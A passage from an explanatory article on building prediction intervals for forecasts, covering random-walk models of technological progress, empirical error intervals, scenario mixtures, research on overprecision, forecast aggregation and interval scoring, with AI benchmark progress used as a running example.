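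The forecaster should calculate growth at each of the three doubling times and keep the whole range, which runs from 11 times to 295 times over two years. Averaging hides that range, and the result depends on which quantity the forecaster averages. The average doubling time is 4.6 months, which gives growth of 36 times. Averaging the number of doublings gives 59 times, and averaging the three outcomes gives 123 times.

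### A random walk with drift

Choosing among published growth rates still leaves out the chance variation of future years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, combined both sources of error in one formula. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y(t), and n(t) is that year's random shock. The shocks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of K. μ is negative when the cost falls, but the same arithmetic works for a quantity that rises.

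Many forecasters instead fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each year's departure from it as temporary, so a bad year doesn't change the forecast for ten years later. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year lasts unless a later shock happens to reverse it, and uncertainty therefore accumulates.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and continue at that rate from the latest value. The variance of the error is

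K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first part, K²τ, comes from τ years of new shocks. The other part comes from not knowing the true drift. The drift is estimated by averaging m past changes, and that average has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by τ, so this part of the variance is K²τ²/m. When the forecast covers more years than the data (τ > m), uncertainty about the drift contributes more than the new shocks do.

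The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years. If K̂ is that estimate, then

forecast error / (K̂ × √(τ + τ²/m))

follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This resembles a normal distribution but has fatter tails, especially when m is small.

Suppose a forecaster has six past yearly changes, wants to look five years ahead, and estimates K at 0.2 in base-10 logarithms. In a typical year, growth then differs from its average by a factor of about 10^0.2, or 1.6. With m = 6, a 90% interval extends 2.015 estimated standard deviations each way, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. Its half-width in logarithms is

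2.015 × 0.2 × √(5 + 25/6) = 1.22,

and 10^1.22 is 16.6. The table shows how much narrower the interval becomes if the forecaster treats her estimates as known facts.

| What the forecaster treats as known | Factor each way |
|---|---|
| The growth rate and the size of the shocks | 5.4 |
| The growth rate only | 8.0 |
| The size of the shocks only | 9.9 |
| Neither | 16.6 |

If the quantity has tripled each year on average, the median forecast for year five is 243 times today's value. The full interval runs from about 15 to about 4,000 times today's value. Ignoring the uncertainty in both estimates narrows it to between 45 and 1,300 times.

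A longer record narrows the interval. With 30 past changes instead of six, the factor falls from 16.6 to 6.6, but only if the drift and the size of the shocks stayed the same throughout. METR's data go back only to 2019, and if the pace changed in 2024, the earlier years are a poor guide to the current rate.

### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. For each past date, they estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

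The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, and Farmer and Lafond firmly rejected the simple version of the model. The model fit much better when they allowed shocks to carry over, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. The yearly change then becomes μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1), where v is a new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors over nearly the whole 20 years.

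The match is partly by design, since they chose 0.63 to fit those errors. Their θ estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which did not fit the errors. Still, one adjustable number could easily have failed to match all 20 forecast lengths at once. In the worked case above, a θ of 0.63 would widen the interval from a factor of 17 each way to roughly 37, though their formula for this version is only approximate and works poorly with so few years of data. For a forecaster with a short record, a factor of 17 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a safe upper limit.

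Farmer and Lafond began their test with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. This gave the test an advantage, because a real forecaster at the start would not have known which to drop. The test also covered costs, whereas benchmark scores have a ceiling that may stop their growth sooner.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Milk in the United States became about 2% cheaper each year, with a K of 0.02 in natural logarithms. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved in a typical year, with a K of 0.83. The worked case's K of 0.2 is 0.46 in natural logarithms, which is between memory chips (0.38) and DNA sequencing and therefore reasonable for a fast-moving technology. Nobody knows whether the same relationship holds for AI, but the pattern is a reason not to use an interval from a slower industry.

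Over long periods, extending the exponential trends in these technologies would have slightly overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and they had less data for longer forecasts.

When two forecasting methods tend to make the same errors, their agreement justifies less narrowing of the interval than agreement between independent forecasts would. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of forecasting costs. One continues the trend over time, as above, and the other, called Wright's law, relates cost to the total amount produced so far. In most cases both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

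### Using the size of past errors

A forecaster can also set an interval without a model of growth, by collecting the errors in earlier forecasts that looked equally far ahead and assuming that the next error will come from the same distribution. If two-year forecasts have typically been wrong by a factor of three, the interval for the next one needs to allow for errors of that size. Past errors reflect mistakes of judgement as well as chance events, so this method can allow for causes of error that nobody has identified.

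Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook*. They started with errors from 1985 to 2002 to build intervals around later forecasts of 18 quantities, such as the price of natural gas and total sales of electricity. For prices they measured errors in logarithms, so that a forecast of three times the right figure counts as being just as wrong as a forecast of a third of it. On a percentage scale, the first is wrong by 200% and the second by only 67%.

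The *Outlook* gave a main scenario with higher and lower alternatives, but no probabilities. The range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values in the test. The Energy Information Administration, which publishes the *Outlook*, does not present that range as a prediction interval, but readers who have nothing better may use it as one. Kaack and colleagues found that a normal distribution with the same spread as past errors did best on nine of the 18 quantities, more than any other method they compared. It also beat the scenarios on almost all of the 18.

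They also tried correcting each forecast for past bias. If earlier forecasts of a quantity had mostly been too low, they raised the new one by the usual error. This made the forecasts worse for most quantities, because the bias did not last. The exceptions were coal production and household energy use. The energy results suggest that past errors are a better guide to the size of future errors than to their direction. This is relevant to AI forecasters, who may want to raise their forecasts because earlier ones were too low.

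We can apply the same method to AI benchmarks using eight of the forecasts graded earlier: the four from Hypermind for June 2022 and the AI Digest medians for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. All were made about a year ahead or slightly less. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.84 in log-odds. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.39 in log-odds on each side of the median. For a median of 50%, that is 20% to 80%.

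Few people would give such a wide interval for a score only a year away. Yet around the contestants' MATH forecast of 12.7%, it would have reached only 37%, well below Minerva's 50.3%, even though its width already reflects the MATH error. One miss in eight forecasts is about what we should expect from 90% intervals. If we leave out MATH, the typical error falls to 0.52 and the interval around a forecast of 50% narrows to between 30% and 70%. A single result therefore accounts for much of the width, and eight errors from two groups of forecasters are far too few to determine how wide the interval should be.

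The eight results were on average 0.43 higher in log-odds than the forecasts. Correcting for that difference would raise a median of 50% to about 60%. Kaack and colleagues' results are a reason to hesitate before making this correction, particularly because the two groups were different people and most of the average comes from MATH and Cybench. A forecaster would have a better case for correcting her forecasts if she had a long series of her own errors, nearly all in one direction.

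### Mixing scenarios

Past errors and past growth are poor guides if something unprecedented is about to happen. The forecaster can then describe several scenarios, give each a probability and a distribution of results, and average the distributions, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Steinhardt's group used part of this method in 2022, when they estimated a 12% chance that a year would pass without significant progress on MATH.

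Suppose that in 2021 Nora forecast the 2022 record on MATH this way. She put a 65% chance on nobody making a serious attempt, in which case the score was equally likely to land anywhere from 7% to 13%. She put the other 35% on a large laboratory trying hard, in which case her median was 35%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. The two scenarios combined give a median of 11.5%, slightly below the contestants' forecast. But the 95th percentile is 56%, and Minerva's 50.3% falls at about the 92nd percentile.

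Nora's forecast shows that a forecaster can reasonably combine a low median with a high upper limit. Someone who starts from the single most likely scenario and adds a few points on each side cannot easily produce such a forecast. However, these numbers are easy to choose after the event, so they don't show what a good forecaster would have said in 2021.

Her distribution also has two humps, one for each scenario, and scores just above 13% are less likely than scores on either side. A single interval doesn't show this, so readers would learn more if she also reported the scenarios and their probabilities. Kaack and colleagues likewise recommend publishing scenarios alongside a probability distribution, because scenarios show what would have to happen for each result.

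The same method can allow for a slowdown. All three estimates of METR's doubling time describe past growth, so none covers the possibility that developers run short of money or chips. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to the horizon doubling only once a year, or fourfold growth in two years, and divide the rest among the published rates. The lower end of her 90% interval would then fall from 11 times to around four. She has reason to include such a scenario because companies cannot keep increasing their spending this rapidly for long.

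The chance she gives a scenario affects the interval more than how extreme the scenario is. If she had given the slowdown a 4% chance, it would have fallen almost entirely below the 5th percentile and barely changed the interval, even if it meant progress stopping altogether. A 90% interval leaves out a tenth of the probability, so if an unlikely scenario would do great harm or good, the forecaster should report its probability separately.

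### People's intervals are too narrow

All of these methods depend at some point on judgement, and people generally judge their own uncertainty badly. Psychologists use the term "overprecision" for being too sure that one knows the right answer. They usually measure it by asking people for 90% intervals and counting how many contain the true value.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to predict the city's highest temperature on a day one month later. Only 73.8% of their 90% intervals contained it. The share was the same when people gave the 5th and 95th percentiles separately. In another experiment, 116 people across the United States predicted the temperature in Washington, DC, and only 29.2% of the directly stated intervals contained the actual temperature.

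Haran and colleagues then tried dividing the whole range of temperatures into bins, such as 40–49°F and 50–59°F, and asking people to give each bin a probability, with a total of 100%. They built a 90% interval from the answers by starting with the most likely bin and adding its neighbours until the probabilities reached 90%. These intervals contained the temperature 88.4% of the time in Pittsburgh, which is very close to the target, and 73.9% of the time in Washington, which is still too low but much better than the earlier 29.2%.

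These hit rates are less precise than they look. Everyone in each experiment forecast temperatures in the same city, on days when the temperatures turned out to be within ten degrees of each other, so one cold spell could have made most of the group wrong together. The comparison between the methods is more reliable, since both were tested on the same weather. The choice of bins also affected the answers, as people in the Washington experiment who worked with wider bins tended to produce wider intervals.

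The bin method may widen intervals without making people less confident. *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) reports ten experiments in which people predicted American football games or other participants' preferences. Some filled in bins, and then everyone rated their confidence in their best guess in the same way. Filling in bins usually raised confidence slightly, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence. Most participants gave most of the probability to bins near their first guess, which seems to have convinced them that the guess was right.

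The intervals calculated from the bins were still usually wider than those people stated directly. Hu and Simmons suspect that people feel obliged to put something in every bin. In two of the experiments, they asked some participants to mark the possible outcomes before filling in the bins. More than 60% then gave some probability to outcomes they had not marked. If Hu and Simmons are right, the extra width depends partly on how the researcher draws the bins, and a different layout might remove it.

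A wider interval, whatever the reason for widening it, may help someone who only needs it to contain the truth as often as it should. But using the bins does not replace thinking about why the answer might be different. Hu and Simmons found that people who became less confident had often noticed outcomes they had previously overlooked. Their participants were members of the public recruited online, so professional forecasters may respond differently.

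People who follow AI closely enough to answer a long survey about it also gave intervals that were too narrow. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One forecast was the share of human contestants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Less than three months later, Carlini found that at most half of the answers to this question could turn out to be right, whatever happened (*AI forecasting retrospective*, 2025).

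Overconfidence can be detected before anyone knows the result, because if two people give intervals that do not overlap, at least one must be wrong. On this question, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result fell inside more than half of them, although anyone could have entered 0% to 100%. Bad luck can make a well-calibrated group miss together on one question, but it cannot explain why at least half of this group would be wrong whatever the result. Carlini reports similar overconfidence on the other questions, among people who expected rapid progress as well as among sceptics.

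People may also give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. In an essay he co-wrote, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that people balance being right against saying something informative. An estimate that Britain has between 1 million and 1 billion inhabitants is certain to be right but tells the listener almost nothing, so people prefer a narrower range and accept some risk of error. If this is correct, narrow intervals may reflect how people answer questions more than what they believe. Anyone who relied on such an interval as a 90% interval would still be misled. The Washington participants earned five cents for a whole survey, so they also had little reason to resist sounding informative.

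### Combining several forecasts

The width of a group's combined interval can be very different depending on whether the organiser averages the forecasters' probabilities or their quantiles. Averaging probabilities means taking each possible value and averaging the probabilities that the forecasters give to a result at or below it. Averaging quantiles means taking each percentile, such as the 5th, and averaging the values that the forecasters named for it.

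Suppose Nora expects a score of 40% and Walter expects 60%. Each has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Forecast | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 40% | 32–48% |
| Walter | 60% | 52–68% |
| Average of their quantiles | 50% | 42–58% |
| Average of their probabilities | 50% | 34–66% |

Averaging the quantiles produces a forecast as narrow as Nora's and Walter's own, centred on a score that both of them consider unlikely. Its width doesn't reflect their disagreement, which is a good sign that at least one of them is too confident. Averaging the probabilities gives a wider forecast, because the variance of the result is the average of their variances plus the variance between their means. Here that is 25 + 100 = 125, so the standard deviation is 11.2 points instead of 5.

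*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives the smaller variance. The narrower forecast is sometimes better. If Nora and Walter were each perfectly calibrated, averaging their probabilities would widen the forecast unnecessarily, which Taylor and Meng describe as a significant problem with averaging probabilities. One compromise is to take the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each value. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, this gives better calibration than averaging them if the forecasters are independent and well calibrated.

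AI forecasters do not meet either condition well. They read the same news, and Carlini's readers were far from calibrated. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, checked averaged quantiles against the results of 49 studies in which experts had estimated uncertain quantities. A standard test would reject the averages' accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, compared with the two or three we would expect if the averages were accurate. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer when individual intervals are likely to be too narrow.

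But neither method can add a possibility that nobody in the group considered. If every contestant in 2021 had given almost no chance to a MATH score above 20%, any average of their forecasts would also have given it almost no chance. Averaging probabilities widens the interval only as far as people disagree, so it can't correct a mistake they all share.

### The cost of excess width

Making every interval enormous is a poor fix for the frequent failure of narrow ones. A wide enough interval always contains the outcome, but it is no help to readers, and a proper scoring rule penalizes unnecessary width.

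One such rule scores a 90% interval by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the 5th and 95th percentiles she really believes. The table applies the rule, in base-10 logarithms, to the worked case above and to a much wider interval.

| Interval around the median | Score if the result is on the median | Score if the result is 10 times the median |
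|---|---|---|
| A factor of 5.4 each way | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| A factor of 16.6 each way | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| A factor of 1,000 each way | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The narrowest interval scores best if the median is right and worst if the median is off by a factor of ten. The widest always contains the outcome but scores worse than the middle one in both cases. Over many forecasts, someone who always allowed a factor of 1,000 would do worse than someone who tried to judge how wide each interval should be.

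An interval can be wide and still be useful. In the example of the quantity that triples each year, the 90% interval for year five ran from 15 to about 4,000 times today's value. That range is little help to a company deciding exactly how many computers to buy, but even its lower end is good reason to reject a plan that assumes no growth.

Widening an interval also does not correct a median that is too low. In the Pittsburgh and Washington experiments, the bin method's intervals contained more of the true temperatures, but their midpoints were not significantly closer to those temperatures. On MATH, an interval symmetrical in log-odds around 12.7% and just wide enough to include Minerva's score would have started at 2.0%. The record was already 6.9%, so part of the added width would have covered impossible scores.

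Wide intervals can make a persistent bias hard to notice. Suppose Walter's medians are always one standard deviation too low on a log scale, and he widens his intervals until 90% of them contain the result. His intervals have to be 39% wider than if his medians were right. A grader who counted only how many intervals contained the result would see no problem, even though 84% of the results would be above his medians and nearly all his misses would be above the interval. To find the bias, the grader also has to check the percentile of Walter's forecast at which each result fell.
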